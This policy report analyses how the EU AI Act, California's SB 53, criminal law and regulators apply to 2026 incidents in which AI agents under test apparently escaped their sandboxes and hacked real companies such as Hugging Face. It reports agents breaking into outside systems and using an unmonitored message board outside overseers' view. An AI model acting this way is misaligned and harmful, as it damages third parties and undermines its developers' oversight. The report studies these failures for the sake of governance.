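### The research exemption in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act is partly a product safety law, and under Article 2(8) it "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where Pistillo works, thinks this exemption ends with any deployment, including inside the company. Article 2(6) separately exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research.

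Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act appears to exempt cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a planned exercise to gather data about a system's intended purpose. That definition does not cover an accident in which an agent leaves the simulation and attacks a real company.

Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of the main architects of the EU's AI Act, conclude that the Act covers neither research nor testing. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* quotes their complaint that this leaves Europeans at the mercy of "dangerous experiments".

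Article 55 of the EU's AI Act suggests that the Act applies before a model is released. It requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks that may come from developing, selling or using them. It would make little sense to require a company to look for the dangers of developing a model only after it had finished developing it. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, agree to assess and reduce these risks throughout the model's life, including before release.

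If a developer sells a model in the EU, its duties probably also cover the period when it was developing the model. Under this interpretation, strangely, whether a company had to secure a test in July would depend on whether it sold the model in October, and a company that abandoned the model would never have had the duty.

### Models that never leave the company

An internal-only research model had the "broadest confirmed role" in the Hugging Face attack, according to OpenAI's report (quoted in Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). If OpenAI never sells that model, the Commission needs another way to bring it under the Act. Pistillo examines four parts of Article 2(1) that might cover internal deployment.

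| Wording in the AI Act | How it could cover internal deployment | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A developer "putting into service" an AI system | The definition includes supplying a system for the company's own use in the EU | Article 2(1) uses this phrase only for systems, although Articles 2(6) and 2(8) also use it for models |
| A developer "placing on the market" a system or model | The definition includes supply for use in the course of business, even free of charge | Few people would say that a company markets something to itself |
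| A "deployer" located in the EU | A company whose European staff use the system counts as its user | It leaves out laboratories that keep the system in California |
| Output that someone uses in the EU | Staff in Europe may use research results that the system produced abroad | The Act's preamble refers to output "intended" for use in the EU, which hardly describes an accidental attack |

Most of these arguments concern an AI system, meaning a model together with the software that lets it act. The Article 55 duties apply to the developer of a model and normally begin when the developer places the model on the market.

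Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, a developer that builds its own model into a system and puts the system into service counts as having placed the model on the market. Frontier developers usually build their models into systems for internal work, because a model needs software around it to run programs and open files. Internal use could therefore count as placing a model on the market, although recitals, which form the Act's preamble, guide judges without binding them. Pistillo finds this argument more persuasive than stretching the ordinary meaning of "market".

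But recital 97 also excludes a model that a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer would say that its research model qualifies. The Commission could reply that research on the next model is essential to the next product, and that a model affects people's rights when it hacks a company that holds their data.

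The same paragraph further supports the Commission's position by providing that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. It also gives the developer further support, because it excludes models used before release solely for research, development and prototyping.

The outcome of the case may depend on how OpenAI made its research model. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats everything a developer builds from one large initial training run as the same model. If the research model came from the same run as a product already on sale in the EU, the Act's duties could cover both. If it came from a new run, the court would have to decide whether the Act covers a model that nobody outside the company can use.

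### The Commission's position

A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told AFP that the Act could apply to any developer from the testing phase if a loss of control had consequences for the EU market, such as cyberattacks.

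This position is practical because it spares the Commission from supervising thousands of harmless experiments, but it is harder to support from the text of the Act. A company that loses control of a model has not thereby supplied it to the European market. The best textual support is probably recital 97's reference to people's rights, because an attack can affect those rights even if the developer intended the model for internal use.

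The position also creates a problem for the Commission. Article 55 is most useful if it makes a company find and reduce dangers before they cause harm. If the Act began to apply only when OpenAI's agents got out, OpenAI had no duty under it to secure the test. The Commission could then criticise how the company reported and responded to the attack, but not the careless preparation that made it possible.

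The Commission can therefore punish a careless test only if it shows that the duty already applied before the model was released. It may intend to do so, since people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

### From information requests to formal proceedings

Officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the European Commission about their incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to investigate developers of general-purpose models, order corrections and impose fines. The developers' duties had applied since August 2025, as Soares explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026).

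The companies may argue that the Commission cannot fine them for things they did before it had that power. The Commission could reply that a poor risk assessment remains a breach until the company corrects it. This reply would work better against a company that changed little after July than against one that stopped and rebuilt its tests.

In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information. Virkkunen, who disclosed the requests at a summit in Dublin, said they covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules, had judged that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the case a first test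 of those rules.

According to a report relayed by Uuk, the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission's position depends on effects in the EU, so the victims' location matters. Hugging Face is an American company, but an open letter summarised by Uuk claims that AI systems also attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents, and Punto Informatico lists European websites among the targets.

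The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, although the decision might be delayed until January. Its sources were anonymous, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission does not appear to have announced proceedings since. Formal proceedings would allow a fuller investigation but would not mean that either company had broken the law.

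### California's rules on internal use

California's SB 53 avoids the main difficulty with the EU's AI Act because it applies once a company begins training a model above the compute threshold, even if the company never sells the model. The statute also counts risks from developing and using a model as catastrophic if they are large enough. Pistillo points out that the AI Act never expressly mentions internal deployment.

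A large developer's safety framework must cover catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send summaries of these risks to the California Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing.

OpenAI was therefore already subject to the law when it ran its July evaluation. The law's requirements for that evaluation depend mainly on OpenAI's own framework. If the framework specifically promised to cut agents off from the internet during cyber tests, the state could penalise the company for breaking that promise, but it could hardly do so if the promise was vague.

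It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack to the state. Since nobody seems to have been injured, the attack would probably be reportable only as deception, and only if the agents misled OpenAI to get around its controls and materially increased catastrophic risk. The unsanctioned message board that METR found is some evidence of hidden behaviour, but OpenAI could answer that using a channel nobody was watching is different from deceiving someone.

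If the attack did qualify, the 15-day reporting deadline would probably have run from 20 July, when OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents, to 4 August. The public might not know whether OpenAI met the deadline, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to start publishing anonymised yearly summaries until 2027.

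There appears to have been no public enforcement action under SB 53 over the summer incidents. The attorney general's November suit against OpenAI instead alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, according to press accounts. These older laws can apply to a test inside a company, but they do not set out in advance how the company must run it.

### Whether anyone committed a crime

Breaking into a computer is a crime in most countries, even during a product test. But the offence normally requires a person with a guilty state of mind. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American statute, applies to someone who "intentionally" enters a computer without authorisation. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, the intruder must know that the access is unauthorised.

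An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot commit these offences. The developer's staff can commit them by ordering the agent to attack a real company, because the agent is then their tool. Nothing public suggests that anyone at OpenAI gave such an order. In the Anthropic incidents, testers presumably wanted Claude to attack something, but they thought the targets were simulated. A person who honestly believes this does not intend to enter a real organisation's systems without permission.

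A recklessness standard would cover more cases. A person is reckless if she knows of a serious and unjustified risk and takes it anyway. American and British computer-crime laws already use this standard for some of the damage an intruder causes. But the prosecutor must still prove that a person meant to gain access or knew that it was unauthorised, so the standard does not help when an AI agent breaks in without anyone intending it.

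A legislature could make it a crime to cause an intrusion recklessly. The first escape would still be hard to prosecute, because an engineer can know that AI models might hack people without knowing that a particular test is unsafe. Later escapes would be easier to prosecute, because a manager who had read about the Hugging Face incident and then approved a similar test without checking that it was isolated would have little excuse.

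Companies can also be guilty of crimes, but usually only when someone who works for them has committed one. American federal law generally holds a company responsible for crimes its employees commit within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. A 2013 EU directive on attacks against computer systems also covers companies whose poor supervision allowed an offence, but only if a person under the company's authority committed it.

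Other areas of criminal law depend less on what an individual intended. In the United States, a company can commit a crime under the Clean Water Act by negligently discharging pollutants into a river. In Britain, a court can convict an organisation of corporate manslaughter if the way its senior managers ran its activities played a large part in a gross failure of care that caused a death. If a badly isolated AI agent shut down a British hospital and patients died, that law might already apply to the developer.

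A British fraud offence in force since September 2025 could also serve as a template. A large organisation is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. A similar law for AI agents could make a developer guilty of failing to prevent an intrusion, unless it had properly isolated and monitored its tests. This would reward precautions directly, and a jury would not have to decide what a machine intended.

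The strongest objection to a criminal penalty is that it might discourage companies from looking for incidents and disclosing them. Anthropic found its break-ins by searching its own records. A company that feared prosecution would ask its lawyers first, and might never start the search. A legislature could limit this problem by making prompt disclosure a defence, at least where the harm was small.

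No prosecution over the 2026 incidents appears to have begun. Criminal law will therefore probably matter more after a disaster or repeated carelessness than in controlling ordinary tests.

### Whether the law applied in time

People who think the law worked can point to a fairly quick response that required no new statute. Within about three months of the Hugging Face attack, the Commission was questioning two of the most powerful AI companies about tests they had run on another continent. Both had already briefed it without a formal request, perhaps because they knew it would soon be able to fine them. California sued OpenAI a month later.

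But all of these steps came after an intrusion into someone else's systems. No regulator seems to have checked beforehand how the tests worked, and according to the Commission, the AI Act would not have applied if the agents had stayed inside. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI called the companies' voluntary reports insufficient. He wants mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate, and more information about internal deployment.

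Suppose OpenAI's agents had instead tampered with the training of the company's next model, without contacting any outside computer. The result could be far more dangerous than the theft of five datasets, because the altered model might be released to millions of users. Going by the position its officials have described, the Commission would not apply the AI Act, and there would not yet be an outside victim under computer-crime law. SB 53 would apply, but OpenAI might have to report the incident only if the agents had deceived the company and materially increased catastrophic risk.

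At present, it is more accurate to say that EU law applied because the harm spread outside the laboratory. California's law applied earlier but let OpenAI decide most of its own obligations.

### What the courts would have to decide

If the Commission fined OpenAI and the company appealed, the EU's courts could settle whether the AI Act applies before release. A ruling on the internal-only model in the Hugging Face attack would be the most useful, because the judges would have to decide whether OpenAI had a duty to assess and reduce that model's risks while the test was running, before any agent reached the internet.

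If courts held that a developer's duty under the EU AI Act began before a model escaped, the Commission could question a frontier developer about a dangerous experiment that had harmed nobody. If they held that the duty began with the escape, or that Article 2(8) exempted the test entirely, the EU would have to amend the Act to cover such experiments.

A case about Anthropic might settle less, because Anthropic had made Mythos 5 available to a limited number of outside partners. If any of those partners were in the EU, the judges might treat the model as already on the market and not decide how the law applies to a model kept inside the company.

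The Commission may also accept binding commitments from a developer and close the case without a fine. The developer would then have to run its tests more safely, but no court would have decided whether the Act already required this before the agents escaped.

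## Whether regulators can enforce the rules they have

To enforce a frontier AI law, an authority needs people who understand the models, information about what developers are doing, legal powers, and the willingness to use those powers against some of the world's richest companies. A serious weakness in one can waste the others. Britain's AI Security Institute has skilled testers but can't order a company to do anything. An authority with strong legal powers can't use them well if nobody on its staff can judge a developer's test results.

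### Staff, budgets and powers

| Body | Staff | Budget | Powers over frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Over 140, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (2026) | — | Can demand documents and evaluate models; the Commission can order changes, take a model off the EU market and impose fines |
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 150 (early 2025, unofficial) | About £66 million a year (2025) | None; tests models if the developer agrees |
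| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | — | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | None; tests models under voluntary agreements |
| California: Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | — | — | The Office receives incident reports and risk summaries; the attorney general can sue for penalties |
| New York: new office in the Department of Financial Services, and attorney general | — | — | From January 2027, the office oversees developers and the attorney general can sue |
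| Illinois: attorney general | — | — | Can sue once the duties begin in 2027 and 2028 |

A dash means that the figure is unconfirmed, not that the body keeps it secret.

The AI Office has grown quickly. An opinion article in European Business Review put its staff at about 85 in early 2025, with only about 30 working on the AI Act. By 2026 the European Commission put the number at more than 125, spread over six units that also promote innovation and robotics. The higher figure in the table comes from Henna Virkkunen's reply to a member of the European Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. On 31 July the Commission announced that 38 more people would join the office to monitor AI companies, according to WTOP News' *EU to crack down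 on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

About 40 people is still very few to read developers' risk reports, follow up incidents, test models and prepare cases that can survive an appeal by a company with excellent lawyers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower count for the unit that evaluates models. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026).

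Hiring is difficult for regulators because AI companies want the same people. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* listed the head of the safety unit and the lead scientific adviser among the posts that were hard to fill. The Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser. The office has also attracted good researchers, including one from Google. But another came from Britain's AI Security Institute, which lost a researcher as a result. Companies also recruit from this small group of experts. An adviser to Ziosi and colleagues' Carnegie report on California's law has since joined OpenAI.

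The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tests AI models, but developers work with it voluntarily. California assigned the handling of AI incident reports to an office that mainly deals with earthquakes, floods and wildfires. The office knows how to manage emergencies, but it needs specialists who can recognise one from a report about a model's behaviour.

### What regulators can find out

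The EU has the strongest powers to get information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the AI Office can require a developer to hand over documents. If these are insufficient, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model and its source code. A formal alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can also lead to an evaluation. If the office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

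These powers are only useful if the office knows what to ask for. It has a tool that lets people who work with a developer, such as engineers and contractors, report wrongdoing anonymously. These reports are probably its best source on internal tests, which outsiders rarely see. The public complaint tool is much less helpful for severe risks. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), it covers AI systems but not the separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. Companies that build products on someone else's model can report breaches of those duties through their own channel.

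California's SB 53 relies on what developers report and gives officials no comparable right to examine a model. The state's attorney general can still investigate under his general powers. If the figures in his suit against OpenAI are right, investigators learned of about three times as many incidents as the company had disclosed publicly.

### The enforcement record

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have fined a frontier developer under a law written for frontier models. Most authorities have had little opportunity. New York's and Illinois's laws are not yet in force, South Korea promised not to fine anyone this year, and the Commission has had its powers for only four months. SB 53 has applied since January, but no authority appears to have taken public action under it.

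In late August, the Commission took its first formal step by sending information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date fits better because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported the requests on 26 August.

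One set of questions covered safety and security, including how a developer protects its models against physical, human and AI-related threats, whether outsiders evaluate them, and how the developer monitors their use after release. The other asked companies to explain how they comply with copyright law and to describe their training data. Mondaq says this second set went to the 30 or so companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office, while the safety questions went to a separate, unnamed group. In The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), the Commission's spokesman described the questionnaires as mostly about safety and copyright, without saying who received which. Neither report shows that 30 companies are under investigation for dangerous models.

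The letters were titled "Simple request for information". For some AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. For developers of general-purpose models, refusing a request is itself an offence, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Article 101 caps the fine for refusing at 3% of turnover, the same limit as for breaching the safety duties, although Christoph gives the maximum as 1%.

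Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* emphasises that a request for information is not a finding that anyone broke the law. The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic that Virkkunen disclosed in October covered similar topics, and the Commission reportedly plans formal proceedings against both companies.

In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The agency has no law specific to frontier AI to enforce, but it could use its general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices against a developer that misled customers about its safety work. Earlier in September, Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios. Congress can demand documents and question executives in public,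 but it can't fine a company. Neither inquiry appears to have led to a penalty.

The most forceful government action of the year, the June export-control directive to Anthropic, did not use an AI law. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this approach "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than regulation under a statute. The American government was willing to act, but outsiders can't tell what standard the companies had to meet or whether they met it.

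### Whether the Commission will use its powers

The nearest guide to the Commission's behaviour is its enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the main duties taking effect in August 2023. Cases against TikTok, Meta and others followed, but it imposed no fines in the first year. Christoph thinks the early cases still made platforms take the law more seriously. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission also used the law in January 2026 to investigate X over sexualised images from its chatbot Grok.

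American pressure might make the European Commission hesitate to use its AI powers. In July, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a competition law for digital markets, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Soares reports that researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to use its powers anyway. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, thought the first three to six months would "set the tone for years".

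The fine against Google suggests that the Commission is willing to anger Washington. A case about frontier AI would be harder because the law is untested and European companies increasingly depend on the models that the Commission might restrict. A Commission official said before August that the AI Office meant to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with developers. This could be sensible supervision or excessive caution, and four months is too short to tell which. Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, expects more orders to correct problems than large fines in the first year. That would be a reasonable start, provided the AI Office checks that companies obey the orders.

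### Fines and the size of the companies

In May 2026 Anthropic said its revenue was running at over $47 billion a year. The maximum penalties look very different against that figure.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of $47 billion | Time to take in that much revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, here about $1.4 billion | 3% | 11 days |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.006% | 34 minutes |
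| California, per violation | $1 million | 0.002% | 11 minutes |
| South Korea | About $20,000 | 0.00004% | 13 seconds |

The EU figure is too high for a fine imposed in 2026. A run rate scales up a recent month's or quarter's sales to a full year, whereas the AI Act uses actual turnover in the previous financial year, which is much lower for a company growing this fast. If a developer had a turnover of $5 billion in 2025, for example, the limit in 2026 would be $150 million. The American figures are maximums for one violation, so many violations could cost much more, but a hundred in California would still cost at most $100 million, or about 0.2% of $47 billion.

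Whether a fine deters a company depends on what it would gain by breaking the rule. A company that cared only about money would obey if

q × F > G,

where q is the chance that the authorities catch and punish it, F is the fine and G is the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose proper tests would delay a new model by a month, and the model would add 5% to revenue. At $47 billion a year, the delay would cost about $196 million in sales. California's $1 million would not outweigh that even if punishment were certain. The EU's $1.4 billion would, if the chance of punishment were above 14%. The expected fine therefore depends as much on the AI Office's ability to catch violations as on the 3% in the statute.

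An order to take a model off the market could hurt a developer more than a fine. If Europe provided a fifth of a developer's revenue, a ban on all its models there would cost it about $780 million a month, and the loss would exceed the maximum fine in less than two months. The American directive of June kept Anthropic's Fable 5 from its users for 18 days without any fine. But a ban also takes the model away from hospitals and businesses that rely on it, so a regulator will be reluctant to impose one, and the company will know this. A narrower order, such as one to switch off a model's access to outside computers until the developer has fixed a fault, would be easier to carry out, so the threat would be more believable.

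Damage to a developer's reputation can matter more than a fine. Frontier developers sell to banks and governments, which don't want a supplier that regulators have publicly found to be careless. A $1 million penalty could be embarrassing enough to change a company's behaviour if it came with a detailed account of what went wrong. This works only if officials publish their findings and customers have a safer supplier to choose. It's unclear whether customers have that choice, because several leading companies disclosed similar failures over the summer.

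### Two attempts to score national rules

In the framework that Prabhakar and colleagues published in August 2026, an evaluator lists all of a government's relevant laws, strategies and guidance as of a fixed date and scores them on 25 criteria in five categories. Each criterion contains detailed questions, which the evaluator scores from 1 (no provision) to 5 (a fully specified provision). If the evaluator can't find out whether a provision exists, they leave the question unscored rather than giving it a 1.

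The overall score is a weighted average:

S = Σ (category weight × criterion weight × question weight × score).

By default, each of the five categories counts for a fifth of the total, and the criteria within a category count equally. Enforceability is one of six criteria in its category, so it counts for one-thirtieth of the total. If nobody could enforce a country's laws, and it scored 1 instead of 5 on this criterion, it would lose only about 0.13 points overall. A separate criterion for the institutions' staff, expertise and authority has the same weight. Prabhakar and colleagues sensibly advise readers to begin with the category results, because a single total can hide such weaknesses.

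The paper does not yet score the eight jurisdictions it discusses, but as examples it suggests a 5 for the legal force of the EU's and South Korea's AI laws and a 2 for Singapore's detailed but voluntary guidance. South Korea's 5 shows the limits of such a score, since its law is fully binding but its fines are tiny.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), published in November, comes closer to measuring what governments do. It reports an assessment of 24 countries that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. The assessors used public evidence to answer 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has a legal duty to report AI incidents, and then placed each country in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators. A country in the top two tiers has "relatively stable arrangements". Some questions required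 more than a written rule, so the assessors looked for a record of enforcement, an exercise or a response to a real incident between January 2024 and August 2026.

| What the country has arrangements for | Countries in the top two tiers, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Identifying and monitoring risks | 16 |
| Disclosure and transparency reports | 10 |
| Organisation, resources and capacity to carry out policy | 7 |
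| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 |
| Registering AI systems and auditing their activity | 6 |
| Reducing risks and controlling deployment | 5 |

The pattern is plausible because a committee can write a standard, but controlling how a company deploys a model requires legal power, technical staff and a willingness to upset the company. The indicators most closely related to enforcement are among the weakest.

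The exact numbers are less reliable. A "no" means only that the assessors found no evidence, so a secretive government could look worse than it is. A country with one enforcement decision can get the same "yes" as a country with fifty. EU regulations count separately for France, Germany and Italy, so a single law can add three countries to a total. The assessors also left out general cybersecurity and data protection rules that don't mention AI. Companies including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent contributed to the report, although it covers only countries and does not rank them or give them overall scores.

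Both projects rely mainly on documents, so neither can show whether an inspector would notice a false statement in a developer's risk report. A direct test would be to give several regulators the same report with known errors and count how many each one finds.

### Private auditors

If governments can't hire enough specialists, they could make companies pay private ones. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. In California, SB 813, as proposed in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to set standards for developers and certify those that complied. AB 1405, from the same year, would have made auditors enrol with the state and given the public a way to report them for misconduct. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that California will soon start designating and overseeing independent organisations that verify AI risks.

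Private auditing firms can pay far more than a government office and can expand without waiting for a legislature to approve their budgets. If they audit the models, the state has to supervise only a few auditors instead of every detail of every model.

The main danger is a conflict of interest, because an auditor that depends on a company's money has a reason to please it. The conflict is worse in frontier AI than in ordinary accounting. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients and can afford to lose one, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a specialist auditor might have two clients. An honest report that drove one away would cost it half its income. A bill that Anthropic shared privately with lawmakers, and that later leaked, would have let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. After heavy criticism, Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of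 the bill.

There is good evidence that the way auditors are paid matters. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment, published in 2013, with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Rechecking would be harder for frontier AI, because judging an AI model is harder than measuring smoke, but the technology doesn't prevent a state from choosing the auditor and collecting the fee.

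A regulator would still have to find enough auditors. Christoph says there are even fewer independent evaluators who can assess frontier models than there are safety staff at the AI Office. The summer's incidents also suggest a shortage, since four leading developers had all relied on one firm, Irregular, for tests that went wrong. A firm that helps to run a company's tests also can't credibly audit whether those tests were safe. Shortages can weaken the law directly, because the EU's Code of Practice excuses a developer from outside evaluation if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

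An auditor also needs enough access. Someone who uses a model through the public service sees it with all its safeguards on, and may learn little about what it could do without them, either inside the company or for someone who stole it. To check a promise about isolated tests, the auditor needs the test records and probably interviews with the engineers. Existing auditors can more easily carry out Illinois's narrower audits, because someone with a background in computer security can check whether a company followed its written procedure.

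With outside auditors, a regulator can oversee more AI systems than its staff could check alone, but it needs its own experts to notice when an auditor is lenient or incompetent. Hiring twenty specialists to recheck a sample of audits would be easier than hiring two hundred to do them all.

### A self-regulatory body like FINRA

Demis Hassabis has proposed a body modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, that would let the industry write and enforce rules. Leading developers seem to like the general idea. In September Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued for industry-led standards alongside government oversight, which they said could prevent a "race to the bottom" (Borak, 2026, *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*). But Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

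An industry body could hire experts more easily than a government department, and it could borrow its members' engineers, who know how training works in practice. It could also update a technical standard without waiting for a legislature. These advantages matter when test methods go out of date within months.

But FINRA depends on federal law and on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which approves its rules. Federal courts have tied FINRA's legitimacy to the SEC's supervision. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official whom Ramzanali and Lenhart quote, concludes that self-regulation can be "a small part of a broader regulatory framework". Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, finds "little evidence" that FINRA polices brokers adequately, even with the SEC behind it.

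A frontier AI body would also have far fewer members than FINRA. FINRA has more than 3,000, so no single broker can do it much harm by objecting to a decision. The AI body might have five large members, each paying a fifth of its budget. If it found one careless, that company could threaten to leave, and the other four might hesitate to support a strict precedent that would soon apply to them. Congress could reduce this problem by making membership compulsory, fixing the fees by law and giving outsiders most of the seats on the board. It would also have to give a government agency the power to reject weak rules and take over cases the body had neglected.

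Money should not be the main obstacle to enforcement. A fee of 0.1% of revenue would raise $47 million a year from a company with annual revenue of $47 billion, enough to employ more than 100 specialists at $400,000 each. A public regulator could hire them if the law let it pay such salaries. Bank supervisors already charge the banks they oversee, and people do not usually treat that as a reason to let banks supervise themselves.

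## Whether governments can act fast enough

A regulator with enough staff and money can still act too late. Legislatures usually need years to turn a proposal into an enforceable requirement, while frontier developers release new models every few months. But in June 2026 the US government cut off users' access to one of the world's most capable models within hours, without passing any new law. The Commerce Department did this by skipping most of the steps that make a rule predictable.

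### From proposal to enforceable duty

| Law | Proposed | Signed or adopted | Duties begin | From proposal to duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | 4 years 3 months |
| California, SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |
| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |
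| Illinois, SB 315 (audits) | 2025–26 session | July 2026 | January 2028 | At least 18 months |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 but could not fine developers of general-purpose models under it until more than five years later. The 2021 text contained no duties for such models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, during the negotiations, and lawmakers then worked out rules for general-purpose models. If they had finished two years earlier, the law would have contained almost nothing about frontier models. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market in August 2025 into compliance.

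California moved much faster, but its legislature had already spent most of 2024 debating SB 1047, so the idea took nearly two years to become law. SB 53 could also take effect quickly because it mostly requires companies to publish and follow their own documents. Illinois has a decent reason to wait until 2028 for its audits, because they require auditors, who need methods to work with.

Governments also postpone rules they have already passed. The EU's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring software, were due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI inside regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. It moved the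 start to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The dates for frontier model duties did not change.

### What could change in 18 months

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 about 18 months before its audit duty begins. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, measures progress by the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), and Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), both estimated that this length doubles about every four months, although the Institute used a stricter success rate of 80%. At that pace, the 18 months contain 4.5 doublings, and

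2^4.5 ≈ 23.

If the best model could complete 16-hour tasks when the governor signed the bill, the best model in January 2028 could complete tasks of about 360 hours, or nine working weeks. An auditor who learned the job on the earlier model would have to judge a company's controls over the later one.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put it at 89 days since 2024 but nearly seven months since 2019. The faster rate gives a rise of about 70-fold in 18 months, and the slower one about sixfold. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks, so nobody can say with much confidence where the trend stands now, let alone where it will be in 2028.

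The length of the tasks a model can complete does not measure how dangerous it is. The tasks are mostly software problems with a clear goal, while a real attack also needs a target, access and some luck. A model that completes tasks 23 times as long is not 23 times as dangerous, especially if defenders have it too. However, a 50% success rate is less of a problem for an attacker who can try again than for a company that needs reliable work. The safest inference is that legislators writing a law can't know what models will be able to do when its main duties begin.

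### How compute thresholds age

A compute threshold can become too high, because better algorithms get the same ability out of fewer operations. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued for three years, a developer could match a model that had needed 10^26 operations with

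10^26 / 2^4.5 ≈ 4.4 × 10^24.

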